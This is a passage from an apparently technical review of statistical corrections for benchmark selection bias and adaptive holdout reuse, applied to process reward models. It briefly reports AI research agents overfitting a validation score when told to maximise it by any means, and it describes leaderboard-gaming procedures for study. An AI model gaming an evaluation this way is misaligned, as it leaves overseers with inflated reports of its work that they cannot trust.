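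The proof that this works requires m/N to approach zero as the benchmark grows. With the default setting, m is 268 when N is 500, which is more than half. The proof therefore provides limited support at that size, and the tests on data are more informative.

#### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and other tasks. They split each benchmark in half 200 times, applied the correction using only the first half, and compared the result with the winner's score on the second half. The average error for the top-ranked model was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. These errors are about 1.4 times as large as they would be on the full benchmarks, because each half has fewer problems.

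Results varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On 50 instruction-following tasks from LiveBench, the error fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so a large bias remained. On 50 airline customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, the correction overshot by 1.59 points.

They also simulated 100 benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true accuracies for 173 systems, and compared several corrections. The last column of the table gives the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation.

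| Correction | Average bias left in the winning score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Averaged half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

Empirical Bayes pulls every score toward the average across systems. It removed little of the bias here, probably because the 173 systems differ so much in quality that the method treats most of the variation in their scores as real. Averaged half-splits left the least bias, but their corrections varied more. Even the best method reduced the root mean squared error by only about a fifth, because a corrected score still has the ordinary uncertainty that comes from testing on about 500 problems.

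Two systems were tied for first place on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026, at 79.2%. Because they tied, their correction is the average for the first two places, 0.90 points, rather than the 1.12 points for first place alone. Their corrected score is 78.3%. The leading score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.90-point correction. This comparison is rough, because each previous record was probably too high as well.

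The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each system an interval containing at least 80% of its resampled ranks, then grouped systems from the top down as long as all the intervals in a group shared at least one rank. This put 13 of the 173 systems in the leading tier. The tier has 24 systems with 95% intervals, and four when the resampling treats issues from the same software repository as a block.

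#### Assumptions and settings

The method assumes that the set of variants is fixed and that the problems are drawn independently from one population. It allows any correlation between variants on the same problem, which suits reward models that choose among the same candidate solutions. The proof also assumes that the variants fall into groups, with exactly equal accuracy within each group and clear gaps between groups. Real variants differ by small amounts, and Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can then leave some bias or remove too much. In the simulation with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the bias was almost zero, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average.

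The choice of m matters most when many variants are nearly identical, as 20 versions of one process reward model could be. In simulations with 100 equally good models, the default m gave a root mean squared error over all rank positions about 50% higher than the best m, which was much smaller than the default. On all 14 real benchmarks, the default gave the smallest correction of the six settings tested. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 1.12 points with the default and 1.91 with an m of 12. A researcher should therefore choose m before seeing the results and also report the correction for a smaller m.

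A public leaderboard contains only the systems that developers submitted. If a developer tested ten versions privately and submitted one, the table omits the other nine, and the correction will be too small. The method works better inside a laboratory that has kept the results for all its variants.

#### Conditioning on the win

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, work out how the winner's score would be distributed across only those repetitions of the study in which the same variant won. This gives valid estimates and confidence intervals for the chosen variant, but both can depend heavily on how close the runner-up was.

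For example, suppose the variants' scores are independent, each with a standard error of 1.94 points on 500 problems. Given the other scores, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The winner's true accuracy can be estimated as the value that would put its observed score at the median of this distribution. If the winner leads by 20 problems, the estimate is less than 0.1 points below the observed score. If it leads by one problem, the estimate is almost 13 points below, because a score that close to the cutoff provides almost no information about the winner's accuracy. Variants of a process reward model will often finish within a few problems of each other, so this kind of correction may be too unstable to report alone. Xu and colleagues also point out that conditional methods need a separate derivation for each way of choosing a winner.

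### When only a shortlist survives a tuning search

An automated search may try thousands of prompts, scoring rules or other settings and discard most of them along the way. The researcher ends up with a shortlist and no complete table of results. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN for this situation. It makes no attempt to reconstruct the search. The researcher freezes the shortlist, sets aside problems that the search never used, and follows these steps:

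1. Split the new problems at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
2. Calculate each candidate's average score on the scoring half, S_k, and turn these averages into weights: q_k = exp(S_k/τ)/Σ exp(S_j/τ), with the sum taken over the whole shortlist.
3. Calculate each candidate's average score on the evaluation half, T_k, and add up q_k × T_k.
4. Repeat for several random splits and average the results. Zhang and colleagues used ten.

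The guarantee depends on both the new problems and the frozen shortlist. Candidates reach the shortlist partly by being lucky on the search problems. Splitting those problems in half afterwards wouldn't remove that luck, because both halves influenced which candidates survived. A researcher who adds a candidate after looking at the SIREN results makes the new problems part of the search. The guarantee applies only to the shortlist this search produced, not to how well another run of the search would do.

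#### Soft selection

Step 2 replaces the usual choice of a single winner with a rule that picks a candidate at random, and the weights are each candidate's probability of being picked. Better-scoring candidates get larger weights, and a lower temperature τ increases the difference. If two candidates score 0.78 and 0.74, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 with τ = 0.01, which is close to choosing the winner outright. With τ = 1, they are 0.51 and 0.49.

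Soft selection, which weights the candidates instead of choosing one winner, makes the uncertainty easier to estimate. When two candidates are nearly tied, a different result on one problem can change the winner, and standard approximations fail at such abrupt switches. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a hard choice of winner, but between 93.7% and 96.0% with soft weights.

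SIREN computes the intervals with the random-weight bootstrap mentioned earlier. A problem can change the candidates' reported scores when it falls in the evaluation half, and the weights on the candidates when it falls in the scoring half. SIREN calculates both effects on the estimate for each problem, adds them over the splits, and multiplies the total by a random normal number. Repeating this 2,000 times with new random numbers shows how much the estimate would vary with different problems, without rerunning the search.

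#### What the MMLU-Pro results show

Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used random search and the prompt-optimization program DSPy, each with four computing budgets, which gave 44 results for each combination of subject and search method. They compared each reported score with a reference value for the soft rule, which they calculated from 100,000 random splits.

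With random search on mathematics, the best score on the shortlist exceeded the reference by 3.06 points on average, while SIREN's estimates differed from the reference by only 0.01. In 23 of 44 cases, relying on the best score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, compared with two cases for SIREN. On law with DSPy, each method led to the wrong conclusion four times.

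However, as the paper acknowledges, the reported differences can include a difference between the rules as well as estimation error from the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, so a candidate that is ten points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat even without luck.

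Another tested method helps separate the two. It chooses a single winner on one half of the problems, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. The table shows how far this held-out score and the ordinary best score exceed the soft-rule reference on average.

| Subject and search method | Best score on all problems | Winner's held-out score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 2.25 points | 0.81 points |
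| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 points | 0.67 points | 0.76 points |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 points | 0.08 points | 0.93 points |

The last column is a better estimate of the winner's curse, though it may be slightly too large because selecting on only half the problems is less likely to find the best prompt. By this estimate, luck added about 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. Most of the excess with random search came from comparing the best prompt with something near the average prompt.

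In one of the apparent reversals, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt and 21.4% with its best tuned prompt at the second-smallest DSPy budget. The paper counts this gain as an error because the soft-rule reference was 19.3%, which is below the default score. But the winning prompt scored 21.1% on held-out data, so a researcher who planned to use the single best prompt could still expect a gain of about 1.5 points.

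A developer who plans to release one process reward model should estimate the accuracy of a single chosen model. This requires either a much lower temperature or the hard choice with repeated splits, and with either method the intervals may be too narrow when candidates are nearly tied.

### When the number of tries is hidden

Readers of a published paper often have neither a table of variants nor a shortlist. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a prominent case. According to Yang and Chen's summary, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, then released the best one. Anyone who saw only the released model's score would have treated it as the result of a single attempt.

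No correction can recover the number of attempts from a single score. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts it would take to make a published lead no longer significant. This resembles the "file-drawer number" in psychology, the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published finding.

#### The sensitivity curve

Suppose a developer tested k variants and published the lead, M, of the best one over a fixed baseline. The null hypothesis is that none of the variants is truly better than the baseline. A large lead is most likely under this hypothesis when all k variants are exactly as good as the baseline, so Yang and Chen calculate the p-value for that case. With scores measured in standard errors of a single model, it is

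P(M > m) = 1 − E[Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k]

This is the one-sided form of the calculation behind Dunnett's test. As before, ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores (r in the inflation formula), and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the baseline's. G is again the luck that all k comparisons share, and here it has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b.

Readers who have both published models' answers to each problem can estimate ρ_b and the standard error of the lead, but not k or ρ_w, because those depend on unpublished variants. The result is therefore a curve showing, for each assumed ρ_w, the largest k for which the p-value stays at or below 0.05.

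Near-identical variants give a developer few extra chances to get a high score by luck. Yang and Chen find that, with ρ_b at 0.5, 27 attempts are equivalent to about 14 independent ones when ρ_w is 0.56 and about five when ρ_w is 0.86.

#### Why the smallest correlation matters

The variants in a real family won't all have the same correlation with each other, and using the average in the formula could make the test too lenient. If 26 of the 27 variants are near-copies and the last one uses a different scoring rule, the average correlation is high, but the unusual variant still gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. Using the smallest pairwise correlation instead gives a p-value at least as large as the true one, provided the variants have equal standard errors and correlate equally with the baseline. Yang and Chen extend the result to cases where the standard errors and the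 correlations with the baseline differ by bounded amounts.

The correlation must also be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. In a family of five fine-tuned Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a median correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores with equal weight. The pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, while most of the random variation in the average comes from GSM8K, where the models' results are much less alike. Under the inflation formula, the winner's curse is 2.3 times as large at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90. The same problem would arise in a paper that ranked process reward models by an equally weighted average of MATH500 and the 30 problems of AIME24.

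Even the correlation between models' scores depends on what a new benchmark would change. The figure of 0.46 assumes new questions from the same mix of MMLU subjects. If the mix could also change, the correlation rises to 0.92, because a shift toward easy or hard subjects raises or lowers all the models' scores together.

Yang and Chen also measured correlations between models' combined scores in other families, assuming that new questions would come from the same mix of subjects. In 12 families of related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the smallest correlation between any two models was 0.57. In three families of 20 models that they trained themselves, the smallest was between 0.42 and 0.45. These language models answered questions directly, so the values are only a rough guide to reward models, which choose among shared candidate solutions and may have more similar results.

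#### The leaderboard audit

Yang and Chen audited 394 leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were not significant even when treated as single attempts, so the number of private variants hardly matters for those 391.

Assuming 27 attempts and a smallest correlation of 0.56, the curve supported none of the other three leads. Two were too small. The third was over a very similar model (ρ_b = 0.87), and the formula does not apply to that combination of correlations. A Bonferroni correction for 27 attempts, which requires no assumption about correlation, still supported the third lead.

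The top-ranked model's claim had a z of 2.61. It would survive correction for 27 attempts only if the smallest correlation between variants were at least 0.69. That figure treats ρ_b and the standard error as known, but the winner's estimates of both may also be favorable by chance. Allowing for this raises the required correlation to 0.85, which is higher than the smallest correlation in any of the 12 public families. On a later version of the leaderboard, a claim with a z of 3.01 passed every version of the test at a correlation of 0.56.

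Yang and Chen checked the method by taking families with known results, hiding every result except the winner's, and repeating the selection on 100,000 resampled benchmarks. The calculated p-values were high enough in all 12 public families. In 18 tests with the families they trained, the method clearly failed once, in a family whose scores had unequal standard errors, and the extended formula corrected the failure.

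#### A claim about a process reward model

Suppose a paper reports that its process reward model chose correct solutions for 390 of 500 problems and an outcome reward model for 365. Only the process reward model chose correctly on 59 problems, and only the outcome reward model did on 34. The lead is 5.0 points with a standard error of 1.9, so z is 2.61 and the one-sided p-value is 0.005. The counts give a ρ_b of about 0.50. The paper doesn't report how many process reward models its authors tried.

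| Assumed smallest correlation between variants | Most attempts the claim could survive |
|---|---|
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 11 |
| 0.5 | about 17 |
| 0.7 | about 36 |
| 0.9 | more than 100 |

If the variants differed only in their final checkpoints, a correlation of 0.9 might be reasonable, and the claim would survive any plausible search. If the authors tried different backbones, training data and scoring rules, 0.5 is a safer assumption. At 0.5, the claim would not survive 20 attempts, the number made by trying five models with four scoring rules each. For the claim to survive 27 attempts, the smallest correlation must be at least 0.64. Pooling questions from several benchmarks could give an estimate above 0.64 even if the correlation of the reported average was below it.

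If the claim passes the threshold, we can strictly conclude only that at least one variant beats the outcome reward model, and that variant may not be the published one. The threshold still limits the overall chance of endorsing a published model that isn't better, as long as the standard error is accurate.

The curve also doesn't correct the size of the lead. If there were 27 equally good variants with a correlation of 0.7, the winner's curse would be about two points by the inflation formula, so the real lead would be closer to three points than five.

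All of this assumes that the authors fixed their variants before seeing any results on the benchmark, so the calculation does not cover variants they designed in response to earlier scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard organizers ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they chose them. Publishing which questions each variant answered correctly is more informative, because readers can then run the m-out-of-N bootstrap without assuming a correlation.

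## Testing again after the results have been seen

A team that builds a new process reward model every week usually designs each one in response to the previous week's score. This makes the team's tests adaptive, so the corrections described so far are not enough.

### Why corrections need a fixed list

Suppose a team writes down k reward models, then measures each one's accuracy on n problems that played no part in choosing them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one measured accuracy misses the true accuracy by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k accuracies misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to 5% gives a margin that covers all k models at once:

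ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

With 500 problems, the margin is 6.1 points for one model, 9.1 for 100 and 11.4 for 10,000. The inequality is cautious because it allows for any true accuracy, but the margin grows slowly when the list of models is fixed in advance. For k models and n problems, it is of order √(log k/n).

Now suppose the team sees each score before designing the next model. A different sample of problems would have given a different first score, which might have led the team to build a different second model, so the second model depends on the test problems. Multiplying by k covers the models the team tested, but the calculation now has to cover every model it might have tested. Even if the team learns only whether each model is better than the last, there are up to 2^99 possible versions of the hundredth model. Allowing for all the possible models over 100 tests raises the margin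 from 9.1 to 27 points. If the team sees exact scores, there are many more possible models.

Ordinary p-values fail for the same reason. They are valid only if the test problems did not influence which model the team tested. If the team kept a change because it raised last week's score, some of the luck in that score carries over when they test on the same problems this week.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the error can reach order √(k/n) after k adaptive tests on n problems when a leaderboard publishes precise scores. To keep the same margin when going from 100 tests to 10,000, a researcher with a fixed list of tests needs about 56% more problems, while one who chooses tests adaptively and sees precise scores may need 100 times as many. Methods that release results more carefully can reduce this increase. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi,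 2026) finds that the number of problems needed to answer k adaptive queries grows as √k in the worst case, which would mean a tenfold increase here.

### Random guessers that score 64%

A standard demonstration reaches the faster rate without any knowledge of the subject:

1. Make 100 lists of random answers to 500 yes/no items.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%.
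4. For each item, submit the answer that most of the 100 lists now give.

A random list has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its score differs from 50% by about 1.8 points on average. After the reversals, the lists average 51.8%. On a typical item, about 51.8 of the 100 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. The chance that the majority is correct is Φ(1.8/5), or 64%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The final submission gets about 320 of the 500 items right, but its true accuracy is still 50%.

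This inflates the score much more than the ordinary winner's curse does. The best single list out of 100 would score about 55.6%. The vote scores higher because it combines small chance gains from every list, and its excess over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π. Its score is more than six standard errors above chance, so it would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions.

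Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, and it would score about 60% here. They ran it on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

### How closely research resembles the worst case

Reward model developers submit answers from real variants, not random answers. These variants are usually similar to each other, so combining the ones that scored well by luck inflates the score less than combining random answers would. In tests on fresh problems, benchmark reuse has also often done less harm than the worst case allows.

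However, combining changes that each appeared to help is normal practice. Suppose a team tests ten small changes to a reward model on the same 500 problems. None has any real effect, but each alters the result on ten problems. If the team keeps every change that raised the score and the effects add up, the final model will seem about 2.5 points better on average. Keeping only the best change would add about one point by chance. The 2.5-point bias is small compared with the 14 points in the demonstration, but it is as large as many published gains.

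Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a more realistic mistake. They generated 10,000 variables for each example, none related to its label. An analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and the holdout, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the 10,000 holdout examples, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give a similar example and think that an honest but careless scientist could make the same mistake.

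How much repeated testing leads to overfitting depends largely on what developers try to do and what they can see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents access to validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate holdout data.

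### Protocols that reveal less

A team can keep testing on the same problems if it learns little enough from each test. Three well-known protocols use different methods to limit what the team learns, and a fourth extends them to a series of replacements.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for checking whether results on one dataset also hold on another. For reward models, the first dataset would be the development problems, which the team can study freely. The algorithm then controls access to the holdout:

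1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B.
2. For each new model, calculate its accuracy on the development problems and on the holdout.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the development accuracy.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and reduce B by one.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold T is 4 points. A model scores 74.0% on the development problems and 72.8% on the holdout, and the noise raises the threshold to 4.6 points. The difference is 1.2 points, which is below the threshold, so the team sees 74.0%. The next model scores 79.0% and 73.0%, and the noise lowers the threshold to 3.5 points. The difference of 6.0 points exceeds it, so the team sees 73.0% plus noise, perhaps 73.7%, and uses one unit of the budget.

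The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout problem would hardly change the probability of any answer. The team therefore can't learn much about individual problems, even by combining many answers. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance τ of the true accuracy until B models have overfitted the development problems by more than τ/2. The number of models the team can test grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit.

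The published formula for the formal guarantee requires a holdout of about 5.1 million problems for 50 models, a τ of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's constants for direct use. In their simulation with 10,000 holdout examples, they used less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting that produced the 63% score. On 500 problems, Thresholdout would have no useful guarantee, and a threshold of 4 points would hide many of the differences that matter in this field.

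#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for competitions, where the organiser mainly needs to know the best score so far. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 2 points.
2. Score the new model on the holdout.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
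4. Otherwise, publish the previous best score again.

A second version needs no chosen step size. It publishes a new model's score, without coarse rounding, only if the model beats the previous best by more than one paired standard error. Suppose the best model so far has solved 360 of 500 problems, or 72.0%. A new model solves 366, winning 23 of the 40 problems on which the two models differ. Its lead of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard error of 1.26 points, so the team sees 72.0% again. The next model solves 372, winning 26 of the 40 problems on which it differs from the 360-problem model. Its lead of 2.4 points exceeds the standard error, so the team sees 74.4%.

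The Ladder limits the damage from random guessing because each record makes the next one harder to set. Even without a minimum step, 100 random guesses would set only about five records on average. The other 95 or so scores stay hidden, so an attacker can't tell which of those guesses beat chance and include them in the vote. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from random variation. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

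For k tests on n problems, the fixed-step version of the Ladder has a worst-case error in the best score of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This error grows slowly with the number of tests, but the constants make the bound loose on a small benchmark. For 50 tests on 500 problems, the smallest error the published bound can guarantee is about 40 points. The version without a chosen step has no proven bound. Its threshold of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, so a new record on the Ladder does not by itself establish a significant result.

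Bertran and colleagues get tighter intervals by returning only one bit, which tells the developer whether the new model set a record. They also fix the maximum number of tests and records in advance. With 50 tests and up to seven records on 5,000 examples, their 95% margins range from 2.4 points for the first record to 4.7 for the seventh. The same formula gives 7.5 to 14.9 points on 500 problems, compared with 8.7 for a fixed list of 50 models. Withholding full scores may do little harm to development. On eight tasks, including training a reward model, AI agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

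The Ladder offers less protection when several groups use the same problems. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If 20 laboratories each ran their own Ladder on one benchmark, they could need about 20 times as many problems as a single laboratory would.

Publishing separate scores by subject also weakens the protection that comes from revealing only record scores. A model can set a record in algebra without setting one overall, so more results become visible. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that appeared to help. When the attacker saw only overall records, the combined system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48% of trials. This rose to 95% when the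 attacker also saw the task scores of each system that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a weekly test would produce. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

#### The Generic Holdout

A team that wants to support a claim, and doesn't need a running score, can reveal even less. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose the following protocol:

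1. Set aside a holdout and use the remaining data freely to develop ideas.
2. Fix the maximum number of tests, s, and the number of successes after which testing will stop, k.
3. Test each new hypothesis on the holdout at significance level p.
4. Report only whether it passed. Do not report the score or the p-value.
5. Stop after k passes or s tests.

The probability of accepting at least one false hypothesis is at most s^k × p. If testing stops at the first pass, the bound is s × p, the same as the Bonferroni bound for a fixed list. In that case, every earlier test must have failed, so there is only one possible model for each week, however the team responds to failures. In principle, the team could have written the whole list in advance by imagining that every model would fail.

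With s = 50 and k = 1, a model passes only if its p-value is at most 0.001. Suppose that in week 12 a process reward model wins 50 of the 75 problems on which it and the outcome reward model differ. Its one-sided p-value is 0.0026, so the team learns only that the model failed. In week 20, another model wins 54 of 75, with a p-value of 0.00009, so it passes and testing stops.

If the team wants to continue until a second model passes, the threshold falls to 0.05/50², or 0.00002, because the choice of models tested after the first pass depends on when that pass happened. The protocol also doesn't estimate the size of the gain. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another small holdout to measure the successful hypotheses.

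#### Replacing one model after another

A team may also want to replace its current model whenever it finds a better one. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a procedure called REUSE for this case. It compares each new model with the current one by the one-sided version of McNemar's exact test and reveals only whether the new model replaces it. At round t, after p earlier replacements and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets an error budget of

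δ = α/(t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the p replacements could have fallen among the earlier rounds, and the powers of K count the possible sequences of winning candidates. The other terms divide the budget between rounds and numbers of replacements. The probability of ever making a false replacement is then at most α, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. REUSE can also spend part of each budget on a lower bound, one that the developer must not see during the search, for the total improvement.

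The standard of evidence rises quickly as more candidates are tested. With one candidate a week, 500 problems, 15% of them discordant, and α at 5%, the smallest reliably detectable gain grows from about 5.5 points in the first week to about 11.2 points in week 50, after two replacements.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification task, where a language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 reused examples, promoting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false replacements over 30 runs, nearly 20% of the total. REUSE and a Bonferroni-style rule both made none, so the experiment doesn't show that counting the possible histories was necessary to avoid errors. REUSE's larger budgets in early rounds did help, since its final system improved by 7.0 points, compared with 2.4 under the Bonferroni-style rule. Promoting the best-scoring candidate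 also gained 7.0 points, so its false replacements made individual claims unreliable but did little harm to the final system.

### Error control for a growing list

Researchers often don't know how many tests they will run. Several statistical methods allow for this, but most account for the growing number of hypotheses and assume that each one comes with new evidence.

#### Splitting the error budget

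A researcher can split a 5% error rate across an endless series of tests, as long as the parts never add up to more than 5%. For example, test t can have a significance threshold of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), which is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second, 0.00045 for the tenth and 0.00002 for the fiftieth. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, no matter when the researcher stops testing.

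A stricter significance threshold corrects for repeated tests on the same problems if the researcher designs every model without using results from those problems. It also works if the researcher learns only that a model has failed and stops testing at the first one that passes, as in the Generic Holdout. If the researcher sees the scores and responds to them, the p-values are no longer valid, even with a stricter threshold.

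#### Online false-discovery control

Splitting the budget makes later tests very strict. Online false-discovery control allows more false positives as true discoveries accumulate. One such rule, LOND, multiplies each threshold by one plus the number of discoveries so far. With the budget above, the threshold for the tenth test is 0.00045 after no discoveries and 0.0018 after three.

To prove this, suppose D discoveries precede a test whose null hypothesis is true. The chance of a false positive is at most D + 1 times the test's basic budget. If one occurs, it is one of at least D + 1 discoveries, so it adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the share of discoveries that are false. The factors of D + 1 cancel, so each test adds at most its basic budget to the expected share of false discoveries.

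The first step requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier results. Testing on a new set of problems each week would satisfy this condition, but reusing the same 500 problems would not.

#### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Researchers may also want to keep adding problems until a result becomes clear. They can't do this with an ordinary p-value, because checking after every batch gives it many chances to fall below 0.05. They can use an e-value instead, which is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

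To compare a process reward model with its baseline, the researcher can start with an e-value of 1 and update it on every discordant item, multiplying by 1.4 when the process reward model wins and by 0.6 when it loses. If the process reward model is no better than its baseline, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. After 15 wins and 5 losses the e-value is 12, and the researcher can add more problems. If the count then reaches 19 wins and 6 losses, the e-value is 28, which is above 20, so the researcher can stop and declare a difference at the 5% level.

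E-values can be combined with a split error budget to test a growing list of models. The tenth model would need an e-value of 1/0.00045, or about 2,200. But the freedom to stop applies only when the researcher tests an already chosen model on new problems. If the researcher designs the next model after seeing results on the old problems, the average multiplier on those problems may exceed 1 even when the model is no better. Sun and colleagues point out that sequential methods generally assume hypotheses fixed in advance, fresh data or a known form of selection.

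| Method | Can the list of tests grow? | Can later models respond to results on the same items? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg | No | No |
| Split error budget | Yes | Only if the researcher sees just failures and stops at the first pass |
| Online false-discovery control | Yes | No |
| e-values | Yes | No |
| Thresholdout | Yes, until the budget runs out | Yes, with noisy answers |
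| Ladder | Yes | Yes, if the team sees only records |
| Generic Holdout | Yes, up to a fixed limit | Yes, if the team sees only passes and failures |
| REUSE | Yes | Yes, if the team sees only which models were promoted |

### A weekly test against one outcome model

The Generic Holdout is the most suitable of these protocols for a team that compares a new process reward model with the same outcome reward model every week. Thresholdout and the original Ladder can't guarantee useful accuracy with 500 problems, and the team needs a yes-or-no answer more than a running score. The table shows how large a lead the process reward model needs if 75 of the 500 problems are discordant. All the tests are one-sided, with a 5% overall error rate.

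| Use of the 500 problems | Threshold for each test | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.05 | 17 problems (3.4 points) |
| Up to four tests, stopping at the first pass | 0.0125 | 21 problems (4.2 points) |
| Up to 50 tests, stopping at the first pass | 0.001 | 29 problems (5.8 points) |
| Up to 50 tests, stopping at the second pass | 0.00002 | 37 problems (7.4 points) |
| 50 tests, with every pass and failure revealed | 0.05/2^50 | 67 problems (13.4 points) |

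A model would need a true advantage of about seven points to have an 80% chance of passing at the 0.001 threshold. Reliably detecting a two-point gain at that threshold would take about 5,800 problems.

The team can therefore follow these rules:

- Make weekly decisions on separate development problems, where everyone can look at the scores and individual solutions.
- Keep the 500 test problems private and let a program return only "pass" or "fail". Bertran and colleagues enforced this limit in their software instead of relying on instructions to the agents. MATH500 is unsuitable because its problems and many results on them are public.
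- Submit a model only if it already beats the outcome reward model on the development problems. Limiting submissions to four a year reduces the required lead from 29 problems to 21.
- Stop at the first pass, then measure the size of the gain on new problems. If the team expects to keep replacing its best model, it should use REUSE from the start.
- If 500 new problems are available every week, test each model on its own set and split the error budget, or use online false-discovery control to screen many models. A year of 50 tests would require 25,000 problems.
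- If the team has already used scores on the 500 problems to design its models, treat them as development problems and collect a new test set.

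## Leaked items, faulty items and what fresh test sets show

All the corrections so far assume that the systems being compared have not seen the benchmark's problems and that its answer key is right. If a reward model has trained on the test problems, its lead can be large, repeatable and statistically significant after any correction, and still disappear on new problems.

### PRM800K and the MATH test set

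Other groups often train process reward models on PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected and released. It contains most of the test set of MATH, a popular benchmark with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the labeling project grew, Lightman and colleagues had to collect labels on several solutions to the same training problem, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set to reduce the risk of overfitting. Training on all of PRM800K therefore exposes a model to 90% of the original test set, and only the remaining 500 problems, known as MATH500, are clean.

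PRM800K has about six labeled solutions per problem, and the labelers knew the correct final answer. Only 14% of the solutions end in that answer, because the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. A new reward model trained on these solutions could learn the convincing wrong answers to a particular problem, then reject them when the same problem appears at test time, without following the reasoning.

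Suppose a process reward model trained on PRM800K is compared with an outcome reward model trained only on the 7,500 official training problems, and 15% of the test problems are discordant. Suppose also that the process reward model leads by 4.0 points on the 4,500 leaked problems and by 1.0 point on MATH500. Its lead on the full test set is then 3.7 points, which is almost seven standard errors and would survive correction for thousands of comparisons. On MATH500 alone, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 1.0-point lead could easily be luck.

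The same data give an estimate of how much the leak contributed. The lead is 3.0 points larger on the leaked problems than on the 500 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 6.6, so a leak is plausible but not established. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this gap, because the 500 problems are a random sample of the test set. The estimate would be too low if the developers had picked their process reward model for its good results on MATH500.

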